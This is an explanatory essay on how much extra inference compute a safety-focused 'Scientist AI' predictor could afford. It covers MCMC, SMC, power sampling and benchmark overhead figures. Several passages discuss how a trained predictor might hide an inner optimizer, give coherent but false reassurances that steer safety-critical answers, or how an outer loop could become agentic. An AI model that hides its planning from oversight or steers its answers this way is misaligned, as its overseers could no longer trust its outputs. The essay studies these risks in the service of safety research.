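# How Large an Inference Overhead a Safety-Motivated Scientist AI Can Afford

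## Scientist AI and where its inference takes place

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that estimates how likely statements are to be true and pursues no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. The paper lists three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and assisting research on how to build stronger AI safely. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and won the 2018 Turing Award. He founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany fund it, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

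Such a system has to do a great deal of inference, or working out from evidence what is probably true. A neural network can learn to give the answer in a single run, or ordinary code outside the network can go through possible explanations step by step and call the network to judge each one. The argument for using outer code is that it is safer, because people can read it and stop it. But it also uses more computation and time for every answer. Whether a developer could accept this overhead while competitors avoid it depends first on what the system computes and what the outer code would do.

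### A network that returns probabilities

The central component is a trained network called the Predictor. It takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true, as a number between 0 and 1. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Predictor returning 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The language models behind chatbots also compute probabilities, but they predict the next piece of text, and a sentence can be very likely to be written even if it is false.

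LawZero plans to rewrite the training data before training, a step it calls contextualization, so that the network learns what is true rather than how text is worded. The rewritten data presents direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a claim made by a particular source. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give an example in *The Scientist AI*: it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote so. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the Predictor has to infer from the rest of the data. This adds to the inference load because the Predictor has to weigh the possible reasons why each sentence exists, whereas a model trained on unmodified text only has to continue it.

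The number the Predictor aims at has an exact definition, the Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight proportional to two factors multiplied together: how plausible the theory was before the data came in (its prior), and how probable the theory makes the data (its likelihood). In the 2025 design the prior favours short theories, and ten extra bits of description divide a theory's prior by 1,024. The probability of a statement is then an average over all the theories:

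P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | x, D) · P(y | x, T)

Here y is the statement, x the context, D the data, and the sum runs over every theory T. The averaging has a safety purpose. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, ordinary training can settle on either. If it settles on the one that predicts no harm, the network will be confident and possibly wrong. An average over both theories still gives the harm some probability.

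Nothing in the formula refers to what anyone wants. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the intended system to the laws of physics, which predict outcomes without favoring any. Two design rules are meant to protect this property: training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have in the world, and the Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

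### Why nobody can compute the posterior exactly

Bengio and colleagues explain the difficulty with rain and wet grass. The probability of wet grass when it rains is easy to state, but the probability of rain when the grass is wet is much harder to work out, because it depends on everything else that might have wetted the grass. One has to consider snow, sleet, sun and their combinations, as well as factors not mentioned in the question, such as sprinklers. Each further unknown with two possible values doubles the number of cases, so thirty unknowns make about a billion combinations and a hundred make more than 10^30. No computer will add up 10^30 cases, and a question about drug safety or a company's behaviour involves far more than a hundred unknowns.

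Answering questions about the world can take a lot of computation even when the description of how it works is short. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can play perfectly, and even strong approximate play takes a large neural network. Similarly, the equations of physics are brief, but using them to simulate molecules takes a great deal of computation. If this pattern is general, as Bengio and colleagues suspect, most of Scientist AI's computation will go to inference, and the total will depend largely on the inference method.

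### Three ways to approximate it

An example with invented figures shows how the methods differ. A river monitoring station reports a sudden rise in acidity, which has three rival explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this reading if true | Product | Posterior | Chance that the water tests acid tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory discharged acid | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
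| The sensor has drifted | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Rain washed acid out of the soil | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The three products add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. The chance that the water tests acid tomorrow is the weighted average of the last column, 0.54. This calculation is easy with three explanations, but realistic problems have too many to list. One can still compute the product for any single explanation, but not the total.

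Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance. The developer writes a program that picks an explanation according to the priors, simulates a reading that fits it, and repeats this millions of times. A network is trained to assign probabilities to the possible explanations for each simulated reading, with a penalty for misplaced confidence. The average penalty is lowest when the network's outputs match the posterior probabilities, so training pushes it towards them. When the real reading arrives, one run of the network returns something close to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Each later query also takes one run. The method is weakest when a reading is unlike anything in the simulations, because the network returns an answer just as quickly and has no built-in step that would improve it.

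Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) needs no training. The code starts from any explanation, say the discharge, and proposes a switch to one of the other two at random. It then divides the product of the proposed explanation by the product of the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, the code switches; otherwise, it switches with a probability equal to the ratio. Going from discharge to sensor drift, the ratio is 0.06 / 0.08, so the code accepts the switch three times out of four and otherwise counts another visit to the discharge. In the other direction, it always accepts. After many steps, the visits settle at 40, 30 and 30 percent. The unknown total cancels out of every ratio, so the code never has to compute it.

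Sequential Monte Carlo, or SMC, runs many candidates side by side. The code draws, say, 1,000 candidates according to the priors, which gives about 100 discharges, 300 drifts and 600 rains. It weights each candidate by how probable that candidate makes the reading, then draws a new set of 1,000 from them in proportion to the weights. The new set has about 400 discharges, 300 drifts and 300 rains. The next morning, a technician tests the water with a separate handheld meter and finds it acidic. The code weights the candidates again, using the last column of the table, and resamples, which gives about 667 discharges, 56 drifts and 278 rains. In larger problems, the code also extends the candidates between rounds, adding details such as which factory it was or how long the discharge lasted. This lets it build explanations in steps and drop poor ones early.

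Both samplers can go wrong when they run too briefly. With ten SMC candidates instead of 1,000, the first draw has about a one-in-three chance of containing no explanation with a discharge, and resampling cannot add one. MCMC has a related weakness, called the mixing problem. Real explanations have many parts, and the code usually changes one part at a time. To get from "the sensor drifted and the factory did nothing" to "the sensor is fine and the factory discharged acid", it has to pass through a halfway explanation that fits badly. If every halfway explanation has a product of 0.00006, the code accepts the first step away from sensor drift about once in a thousand proposals, and a short run will assign near-certainty to whichever explanation it started from.

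Training a network moves this danger to an earlier stage but does not remove it. Bengio and colleagues compare the space of theories to a landscape in which altitude is probability, and training to the task of someone with poor sight who must find all the mountains using only an altimeter. A network may do better than MCMC here because it can use the peaks it has already found to guess where others might be, but it is not guaranteed to find them all. If it misses a mountain in training, it will also leave that mountain out of every later answer, whereas a sampler gets a new chance with each run.

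### The case for search outside the network

An explicit sampler is outer code of the MCMC or SMC kind that proposes candidates, weighs them, and keeps or rejects them. The safety case for spending compute on one begins with the claim that hard questions need iteration. Working out a Go position or checking a long proof takes steps that build on earlier steps, and one run of a network can perform only a fixed number of them because it has a fixed number of layers. The claim is difficult to dispute for the hardest questions. It is much weaker for common ones, since training can store the results of extensive past search in the network's weights. A network that has seen ten thousand similar river readings doesn't need to search when the next one arrives. The claim applies most to unfamiliar questions, and there the 2025 paper acknowledges that a network's immediate answers are not always coherent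 and that people can manipulate them with carefully built inputs.

If hard questions call for search, and training rewards correct answers to them, then training may favour weights that carry out a search inside the network. Researchers call such a learned process an inner optimizer. A hidden search for the best explanation of a river reading would be harmless in itself. But it would be hard to see from outside the network how the search ranks its candidates, and a process that can compare explanations by their fit to the data might also compare answers by their effect on the reader.

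Bengio and colleagues have two replies. The earlier one, from 2025, is that the network never has enough computation for all the inference it has to do, so a long-term plan to seize power would use up resources that prediction needs, and training would remove it. This is a fair argument against harmful plans, but it does not rule out search in general, because a search that improves predictions is worth the computation it uses.

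The later reply is the main result of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after a safety check has withheld the riskiest ones, would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit. To bring about a serious harm, they argue, a Predictor would have to give many false reassurances that all fit together. Few networks have errors arranged in that way, and training has no reason to look for them, since it gets no signal about what the answers bring about. The theorem puts this as a bound:

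probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks, before training, in any group of networks with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper gives a sense of scale with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10^-20000.

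Bengio and colleagues offer that figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A critic would focus on independence, because an inner optimizer is the sort of thing that would correlate errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern of errors stays rare whatever produces it, and that training could concentrate on it only by accident. That may be right, but the proof is short only once one grants that C and R are small, and the support for that consists of structural arguments. Neither number can be computed directly, and tests on trained networks could show that a proposed value of R is too low but could not certify it. The paper also leaves one worry unresolved, which is that an inner optimizer in the weights could give coherent explanations in general while steering the answers that matter for safety. Outer search is best seen as insurance in case this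 reasoning fails, and its value depends on how far one trusts the bound.

Running the search in code outside the network is a form of insurance because people can inspect and control it. A programmer can log every candidate, cap the number of proposals and halt the run at any moment. Others can check the line of code that decides which candidates to keep. Researchers have much weaker tools for a search spread across a network's internal activity. However, a log of a million candidates is too long to read in full, so people would inspect samples or rely on another program to check it.

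The first of two deeper objections is that a network may still plan within a single run. The sampler has to call some network to propose or score candidates, and each call is a full run through all the layers. Adding a visible outer search does not remove the network's capacity for hidden search. It may weaken the incentive, since the network no longer has to solve the whole problem at once, but training still rewards good proposals, and one good proposal can replace many poor ones. Commercial pressure adds to this incentive, because the obvious way to reduce the sampler's compute is to use a network whose first proposals are nearly right. Such a network does internally part of the search that the designer wanted in the open. Some of the overhead is therefore necessary for the safety property itself, and engineering cannot remove it without removing some of the safety. A designer could instead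 use a smaller, shallower network with more outer steps and accept the extra overhead. The LawZero papers' arguments about hidden planning are theoretical, so they don't measure how much of it a given amount of outer search would prevent.

The other objection is that the loop can itself become an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how this would happen. Someone repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to reach a goal, has outside code carry out the answers, and feeds the new observations back in. Even if every call is an honest prediction, the whole system still pursues the goal. The 2026 paper also accepts that a complete system may be agentic even when its Predictor is not.

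An MCMC run differs from an agent's loop in what it passes from step to step. The run carries candidate explanations, ranks them by probability, takes no action in the world and discards its state when the query ends. An agent carries a goal and a stream of observations. Anyone who can read the code can tell the two apart, which is a reason to keep the loop outside. The distinction is less clear once the loop may use tools, for instance to search a database or run a simulation while it weighs explanations. In that case, Bengio and colleagues require that each tool call serve to reduce the error on the current query, and that any learned component that chooses the calls have better prediction as its objective and ignore effects in the world.

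### What LawZero has chosen

LawZero's design favors amortized inference over an explicit sampler, in particular with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce candidates with a frequency proportional to a given score. The 2025 paper names MCMC as one possible method but rejects it as potentially "very slow and inaccurate", mainly because of the mixing problem. With amortized inference, most of the computation happens once, in training, and more computation brings the network closer to the true posterior without more real data. The same paper notes that researchers had so far tried these methods only on narrow scientific problems, where theories are short and a network far smaller than the leading models can generate them.

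The 2025 plan already allowed extra computation at query time. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the tree search that the Go program AlphaGo adds to its network, and to the written reasoning of recent language models. The system could spend a variable amount of time generating explanations, arguments and proofs before giving a probability. They expect this to improve accuracy and strengthen the defence against inputs that an attacker has tuned to mislead the network.

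The 2026 paper turns this option into two routes to an answer, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms "system 1" and "system 2". On the system 1 route, the Predictor returns its estimate from a single run. On the system 2 route, a second trained model, the Explainer, first generates a small set of unobserved statements relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are, the system samples their truth values from those probabilities, and the Predictor then estimates the answer given those values. The system can repeat this with several sets and return the average answer, along with the statements as a record of the reasoning.

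In the river example, a Predictor that overlooked the sensor might initially assign a probability of 0.7 to the water testing acidic tomorrow. The Explainer then proposes the statement "the sensor has drifted", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.3. The Predictor puts the chance of acidic water at 0.1 if the sensor has drifted and 0.73 if it has not, which gives a weighted average of 0.54. If the Predictor's probabilities were already perfectly consistent with one another, averaging over the truth of any statement would return the original answer. The extra step helps because a network often answers narrower questions better than the broad one. The paper therefore treats the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an authority on what is true.

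The LawZero design is only partly an explicit sampler. The repetition and averaging count as search in outer code, because a programmer can count the rounds, read the statements and stop the process. But the hard part of the search is choosing which explanations to consider, and the Explainer does that. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a "learned amortized proposal model", meaning another trained network. The procedure they describe also has no step like the one in MCMC that accepts or rejects a candidate by comparing scores. More rounds will reduce the noise in the average, but they will not add an explanation that the Explainer never suggests. A plain MCMC run whose random moves can reach every explanation would eventually find it, though this could take a very long time.

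Fornasiere and colleagues defend the arrangement by separating the component that generates ideas from the one that judges them. The first, which they call the generator, may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, so long as the second, a neutral estimator, judges them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Safety then depends mostly on the estimator, which is the Predictor and gives each judgement in a single run. Hidden search remains a worry with the second route, but it is harder for a false reassurance to pass, because it would have to be written out as a chain of statements whose probabilities are consistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this test misses beliefs inside the network that are never expressed as statements.

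A system 2 answer also takes more compute than a system 1 answer, which needs one run of the Predictor. If a system 2 answer uses 20 sets of five statements, and every judgement takes one run, it needs 20 runs of the Explainer and 120 of the Predictor.

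## How the overhead is defined and what has been measured

A fair measure of overhead compares the compute needed to reach the same accuracy, and LawZero's papers do not give one. The 120 Predictor runs in that example do not by themselves amount to an overhead of 120, because a system 1 answer uses less compute but is also less accurate. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that put MCMC or SMC loops around ordinary language models. None of them tests a Scientist AI, and most sample text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, rather than theories about the world. They are still informative because their overhead also comes from repeated calls to a large network, and because the samplers run into the difficulties that theory predicts.

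### Cost, accuracy and waiting time

The overhead factor k is a ratio of two costs at the same accuracy:

k = (cost of an answer from the explicit sampler) / (cost of an equally accurate answer from a named rival)

Overhead here means extra computation, which researchers count in runs of the network, seconds of processor time, or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes). If k is 5, a developer who uses the sampler needs five times as much computation per answer as a competitor whose answers are equally good.

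The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy when both systems have the same budget. It is easier to measure than k, because an experimenter can fix the budget and score each system once, whereas measuring k requires adjusting one system until the scores match. Latency is the time a user waits for the answer, and it can change independently of the amount of computation. If a chip works on 64 candidate answers in parallel, the computation grows 64-fold, but the wait may hardly grow.

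These experiments mostly measure accuracy by counting correct final answers, but a Scientist AI's Predictor needs to return probabilities close to the posterior. A sampler could find many right answers and still be overconfident about the wrong ones.

Converting an accuracy gap into a value of k requires a curve of accuracy against compute. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured one for Dream-7B, a language model that starts from a fully masked text and fills in the blanks over many steps. They ran SMC with one to four candidate texts and averaged the scores on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The average was 51.9 percent with one candidate, 53.9 with two, 55.6 with three and 56.4 with four. In a separate test, they compared SMC with best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers independently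 and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. With the same budget, SMC scored 57.5 and best-of-N scored 55.5.

To calculate k from this result, we need the number of candidates at which SMC matches best-of-N. In that test, best-of-N used four candidates and gained 2.3 points over a single run. On the curve, SMC gains 2.0 points with two candidates and 3.7 with three, so by linear interpolation it would need about 2.2 candidates to gain 2.3 points. Dividing 2.2 by four gives a k of about 0.55, which means SMC uses a little over half as much compute as best-of-N at equal accuracy.

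The estimate is rough. The single run scored 51.9 in the first test and 53.2 in the second, a difference more than half the size of the gap being converted. For LLaDA-1.5, another model of the same kind, the curve runs 49.3, 51.7, 51.4 and 52.1. Only 0.4 points separate two candidates from four, so a small error in measured accuracy could double or halve k. If the rival's accuracy is higher than the sampler's curve ever reaches, k has no finite value, because no amount of compute will close the gap.

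### Power sampling

Much of the recent work starts from power sampling, a method that Karan and Du (2025) proposed in *Reasoning with Sampling* as an alternative to extra training. They tested whether outer code could get better reasoning from base models, which have mostly learned only to predict text. They compared the results with those of models trained further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each training problem and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

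A base model assigns a probability p(x) to any complete text x. Power sampling draws texts in proportion to p(x)^α rather than p(x). Karan and Du set α to 4, so a text that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. The idea is that a model's most probable solutions tend to be its correct ones, and that reinforcement learning may largely concentrate the model on solutions it could already produce.

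Developers can already sharpen a model with little compute by using low-temperature sampling, which raises the probability of each next token to a power as the model writes. An example with invented figures shows how its effect differs from that of power sampling. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. The second has probability 0.6 and splits evenly into three continuations, so each complete text has probability 0.2. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, making the second more likely. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete texts, which gives the openings weights of 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, making the first more likely. These weights depend on where each opening leads, which no simple rule for the next token can take into account. There are far too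 many possible continuations to add up, so Karan and Du use MCMC.

Their code first has the model write a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in the text, discards everything after that position and has the model write a new ending. The code accepts the rewritten text x′ in place of the current text x with probability

A(x′, x) = min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}

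where q(x′ | x) is the probability that the rewriting step turns x into x′. The q terms correct for a rewriting step that produces some texts more readily than others. In the river example, each switch was as likely to be proposed in one direction as in the other, so these terms cancelled. The general rule is called the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. After ten such steps, the code adds another block of 192 tokens and runs ten more steps over the whole text so far. It continues in this way until the answer is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

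The cost follows from the length of the rewritten endings. When the text is j blocks of B tokens long, a random cut leaves on average half of it, jB/2 tokens, to rewrite, and the code does this N times. Adding up over all T/B blocks gives about N·T²/(4B) tokens. Ordinary generation writes T tokens, so the multiplier is

N·T / (4B)

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the answers averaged 679 tokens. With N = 10 and B = 192, the multiplier is 8.84, so an answer of average length requires generating about 6,000 tokens.

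The table gives the percentage of correct answers. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems, and the GPQA subset has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
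| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Base model | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beats the base model by as much as 52 points, but much of that gain is available with almost no extra compute. On MATH500, low temperature alone raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 69.0, and power sampling adds another 5.8 points using nearly nine times as many tokens. Karan and Du's GRPO models were trained on mathematics problems, and on mathematics the two Qwen GRPO models score 3.4 to 3.7 points higher than power sampling. Power sampling does better on programming, which the GRPO models were not trained on. For Phi-3.5-mini, however, GRPO training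 lowered the HumanEval score below the base model's, so beating GRPO on that benchmark is weak evidence for power sampling.

Karan and Du also tested power sampling on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general-helpfulness benchmark in which another language model grades the responses. Power sampling scored about half a point to one point higher than GRPO for all three models. This suggests the method is not limited to questions with checkable answers, although the grades measure how helpful a response is, not whether its claims are true.

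The 8.84 figure is therefore not a value of k. It overstates k relative to one ordinary answer, because the sampler's answers are better, and understates k relative to GRPO on MATH500, because the sampler's answers are worse there. These comparisons also leave out the compute used for GRPO's training, which matters for deciding when training a replacement is worthwhile.

One result favours sampling for a system that has to consider several explanations at once. Karan and Du drew repeated answers to each MATH500 problem and measured how often at least one was correct. As the number of answers grew, GRPO's score soon levelled off, while power sampling's kept improving and eventually matched the base model's. Unlike GRPO training, power sampling had not narrowed the range of solutions the model produced.

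### Where extra steps stop helping

Accuracy on MATH500 rose with the number of steps per block, N, until N = 10 and then stayed roughly flat. Using two steps instead of none raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and going from two to ten added no more than another 3 to 4. Since the token multiplier is proportional to N, ten steps use five times as many tokens as two.

Running time keeps growing as the number of steps increases, even after accuracy has stopped improving. In *PreSTO*, Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026) timed power sampling on programming problems with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. With ten steps, it took 6.5 times as long as a single low-temperature answer. With twenty steps it took 12.2 times as long, and with thirty, 18.4 times.

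A curve may be flat because the chain has reached its target distribution, so further steps only draw more samples from it. It may also be flat because the mixing problem has trapped the chain in one region, where it returns small variations on the same answer.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper from Karan and Du's, with a similar title), argue that power sampling often gets stuck on one strategy. A mathematical proof contains a few decisions, such as whether to use induction or contradiction, and many tokens that work out their consequences. To change strategy, the sampler has to cut the text before the decision. If the decision comes 30 tokens into a proof of 1,500 tokens, a random cut has a 2 percent chance of falling early enough, and ten steps have an 18 percent chance of including at least one such cut. The model must then choose the other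 strategy, and the sampler must accept the new version.

Zhou and colleagues therefore cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, which they treat as a sign of a decision. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions under this method, but can grow with the number of tokens when cuts are random. Their sampler scored higher than the random-cut version on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA. Both samplers aim at the same distribution, so the improvement suggests that the random-cut chain had not yet reached it. The flat part of Karan and Du's curve is therefore weak evidence that ten steps are enough.

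In one run, Jiang and colleagues recorded the acceptance probability of 4,621 rewritten texts. Of these, 2,814 (61 percent) each had at least a 99 percent chance of being rejected. A sampler that has already found the best answer would also reject most proposals, so these figures do not show that the sampler was stuck. However, the developer still pays for the compute used to generate each rejected text.

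Choosing better places to cut and resample the text can reduce the overhead. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) skip stretches where the model has little doubt and concentrate their proposals on the rest. They report speeds up to 12.6 times that of ordinary power sampling, with the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the speed comes from using an approximate sampler, which is not guaranteed to converge to the original target. Because the sampler uses the model's own uncertainty to decide where to search, it will seldom return to an early step that the model got wrong with confidence.

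Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Power-SMC* that sharpening cannot recover correct solutions if the base model gives them almost no probability. LawZero's Explainer would face the same limit, no matter how much sampling it used.

### Serial steps and parallel candidates

A Metropolis-Hastings chain has to run in sequence, because each change to the text depends on whether the previous one was accepted. SMC can extend many candidates at the same time. Azizi and colleagues built Power-SMC, an SMC version of power sampling, to take advantage of this, and calculated the inference overhead of each approach.

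Their unit is one run of the network that produces the next token for one text. An SMC sampler with J candidates and answers of T tokens needs J·T units. A chip that handles J texts together processes more tokens per second than it does with one text, and they call the improvement s(J). The waiting time is then proportional to

T · J / s(J)

If s(J) equalled J, any number of candidates would take as long as one. For the serial sampler, they count the original draft as well as all the rewriting and arrive at about

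T · (1 + N(T/B + 1)/4)

With Karan and Du's settings, this gives a multiplier of 12.3. The shorter formula gives 8.84 because it leaves out the draft and rounds down the sum over blocks. With blocks of 64 tokens and answers of 2,048 tokens, the multiplier is about 83. Even a serial sampler that only rewrites its latest block has an expected multiplier of 1 + N/2, or 6 for ten steps, and better software for running the network cannot remove this overhead.

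Power-SMC keeps 64 candidates. After each token, the code multiplies a candidate's weight by p^α/q, where p is the base model's probability for that token and q is the sampler's. Every 64 tokens, the code computes the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is 64 if all candidates have equal weight and 1 if a single candidate has all of it. When it falls below 32, the code resamples. The code also raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens so that early differences do not eliminate too many candidates.

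The results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 were:

| Method | Correct (%) | Time relative to one ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 49.8 | 1.00 |
| One low-temperature answer | 62.8 | 1.24 |
| Serial power sampling | 70.6 | 28.30 |
| Power-SMC, 64 candidates | 71.5 | 1.61 |
| Best-of-64 | 67.0 | not given |
| GRPO | 74.0 | not given |

Across four models and four benchmarks, serial power sampling took 10.3 to 43 times as long as one ordinary answer, and Power-SMC took 0.76 to 3.14 times as long. Ratios below 1 presumably reflect shorter answers. Of the methods that need no extra training, Power-SMC was the most accurate in 13 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. It needed only about 3 gigabytes of memory on top of 15, because candidates copied from the same earlier candidate can share stored results until their texts diverge.

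The same study's HumanEval comparison with GRPO needs caution because the GRPO score may come from a different test set-up. Azizi and colleagues report 78.1 percent for Power-SMC and 56.1 percent for GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B. The GRPO score is identical to Karan and Du's, but the base model scored 64.0 percent in Azizi and colleagues' tests, nearly twice the 32.9 percent that Karan and Du found. The MATH500 comparison does not have this problem, since the base model scored 49.8 percent in both studies.

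The ratio of 1.61 measures waiting time, not computation. Power-SMC still runs the network for 64 texts, and it finishes quickly because a chip that generates one text at a time leaves most of its capacity idle. Producing 64 candidates in 1.61 times the time means that the chip processed about 40 times as many tokens per second. A company that serves many users has already filled that idle capacity with other people's queries, so each set of 64 candidates could displace close to 64 ordinary answers. The serial sampler does the work of about 28 ordinary answers, so on a busy server it may displace fewer of them than Power-SMC does, which gives a user who can wait a reason to choose it.

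Jiang and colleagues make a similar trade within the serial method. Before it is known whether the chain will accept a proposal, their code generates the rewritten texts that later steps might need, then discards those they don't. This does not change the sampler's statistical behaviour, and it made ordinary power sampling a median of 1.71 times faster. On the programming problems with Qwen3.5-9B, 100 steps took 375 seconds instead of 539, and a better rule for guessing which texts would be needed cut this to 275. With the better rule, the chain completed about 6.5 steps per batch of up to 20 rewritten texts, so it generated up to about three texts for each step. The choice of software also matters, since the plain sampler took 357 seconds for the same 100 steps on a different serving program.

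Parallel candidates are a weaker substitute for a long chain when the aim is a full posterior. After each resampling, the 64 candidates in Power-SMC descended from only about 14 distinct texts. This does little harm when the aim is one good solution, but a Scientist AI also has to keep track of unlikely explanations. If a dangerous explanation has a posterior probability of 1 percent, 64 independent draws from the exact posterior would miss it 53 percent of the time. Including it with 95 percent probability would take about 300 independent draws, and more if many draws share an ancestor.

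### The choice of rival

The same sampler run can have a large overhead or almost none, depending on what it is compared with. Luo and colleagues measured this on LLaDA-1.5 with their SMC method, which weights each candidate text by the model's accumulated confidence in the words it has filled in. They compared SMC with four candidates against a single run and against best-of-four, on HumanEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

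| Method | Seconds per GSM8K problem | Correct (%) | Seconds per HumanEval problem | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1.96 | 79.5 | 2.81 | 37.7 |
| Best-of-four | 6.18 | 81.8 | 5.32 | 40.2 |
| SMC, four candidates | 6.31 | 82.2 | 5.45 | 41.7 |

On GSM8K, SMC took 3.2 times as long as a single run but only 2 percent longer than best-of-four. Nearly all the extra time over a single run comes from generating four texts, and the weighing and copying add 0.13 seconds. The accuracy advantage over best-of-four is 0.4 points, or about five of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. That is too small to rely on, and the same model with four candidates scored 80.7 in Luo and colleagues' main experiment. When answers were allowed to be longer, the advantage grew to 1.8 points and SMC took 8 percent longer than best-of-four.

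Other studies also find that an explicit sampler compares well with best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues let best-of-N generate at least as many tokens as their sampler, which still scored higher in most settings. Azizi and colleagues found that Power-SMC did better than best-of-64 in all six of their comparisons. If a competitor is already generating many answers and keeping the best, k may well be below 1, in which case a developer who prefers outer search for safety reasons would have no overhead relative to that competitor.

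The strongest rival varies with the task. At equal compute on Dream-7B, Luo and colleagues also tested a majority vote, in which the most common final answer wins. The vote scored 81.9 on GSM8K, against 78.9 for SMC, but 37.6 on the harder MATH benchmark, against 45.4 for SMC. They also tried a simple MCMC method that repeatedly erased one block of the text and rewrote it. Averaged over four benchmarks, it gained 0.7 points over a single run, while SMC gained 4.3. A value of k measured on one type of question cannot be carried over to another.

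The most commercially important rival is a reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before answering. Power sampling generates about 6,000 tokens to produce a 679-token solution, and a reasoning model may generate as many. If it did, and the two were equally accurate, k would be close to 1. None of these experiments tests that case directly. Karan and Du's GRPO models averaged 671 tokens on MATH500, so they did not write the long chains of thought that such a test would need.

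Azizi and colleagues also applied their samplers to Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to reason at length. On MATH500, Power-SMC raised its score by 4.2 points, from 73.6 to 77.8, compared with a gain of nearly 22 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to reason at length. On HumanEval, the serial sampler lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 46.8 to 45.7. Azizi and colleagues say this happened because strong sharpening from the first token makes the model finish its reasoning too early. Power-SMC, which sharpens gradually, raised the score from 46.8 to 50.6.

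These results suggest that sampling helps less once a model has learned to reason. Its overhead also rises, because the serial multiplier N·T/(4B) grows with the length of the text. With Karan and Du's settings, sampling over a 6,000-token chain of thought would multiply the tokens by 78. Larger blocks could reduce this multiplier, but they need more steps. The value of k relative to a reasoning model therefore depends on whether the sampler replaces the written reasoning or is applied to it, and the estimates for the two cases differ by a factor of nearly 80.

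The text-sampling experiments used models with roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The multipliers should carry over to larger models because the number of tokens a sampler generates does not depend on network size, but the accuracy gains may not, since a stronger model makes fewer errors that sampling could correct.

### Sampling explanations instead of text

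An experiment in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) comes closer to what a Scientist AI would do, sampling hypotheses written in plain English and weighting them by how well they fit the data. It builds on an existing method in which a language model repeatedly revises one written rule, such as "the label is 1 if the digits add up to an even number", after seeing the rule's errors. That method always accepts the revision, so one bad change can overwrite a good rule. In 15 runs on a simple straight-line problem, its test error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30.

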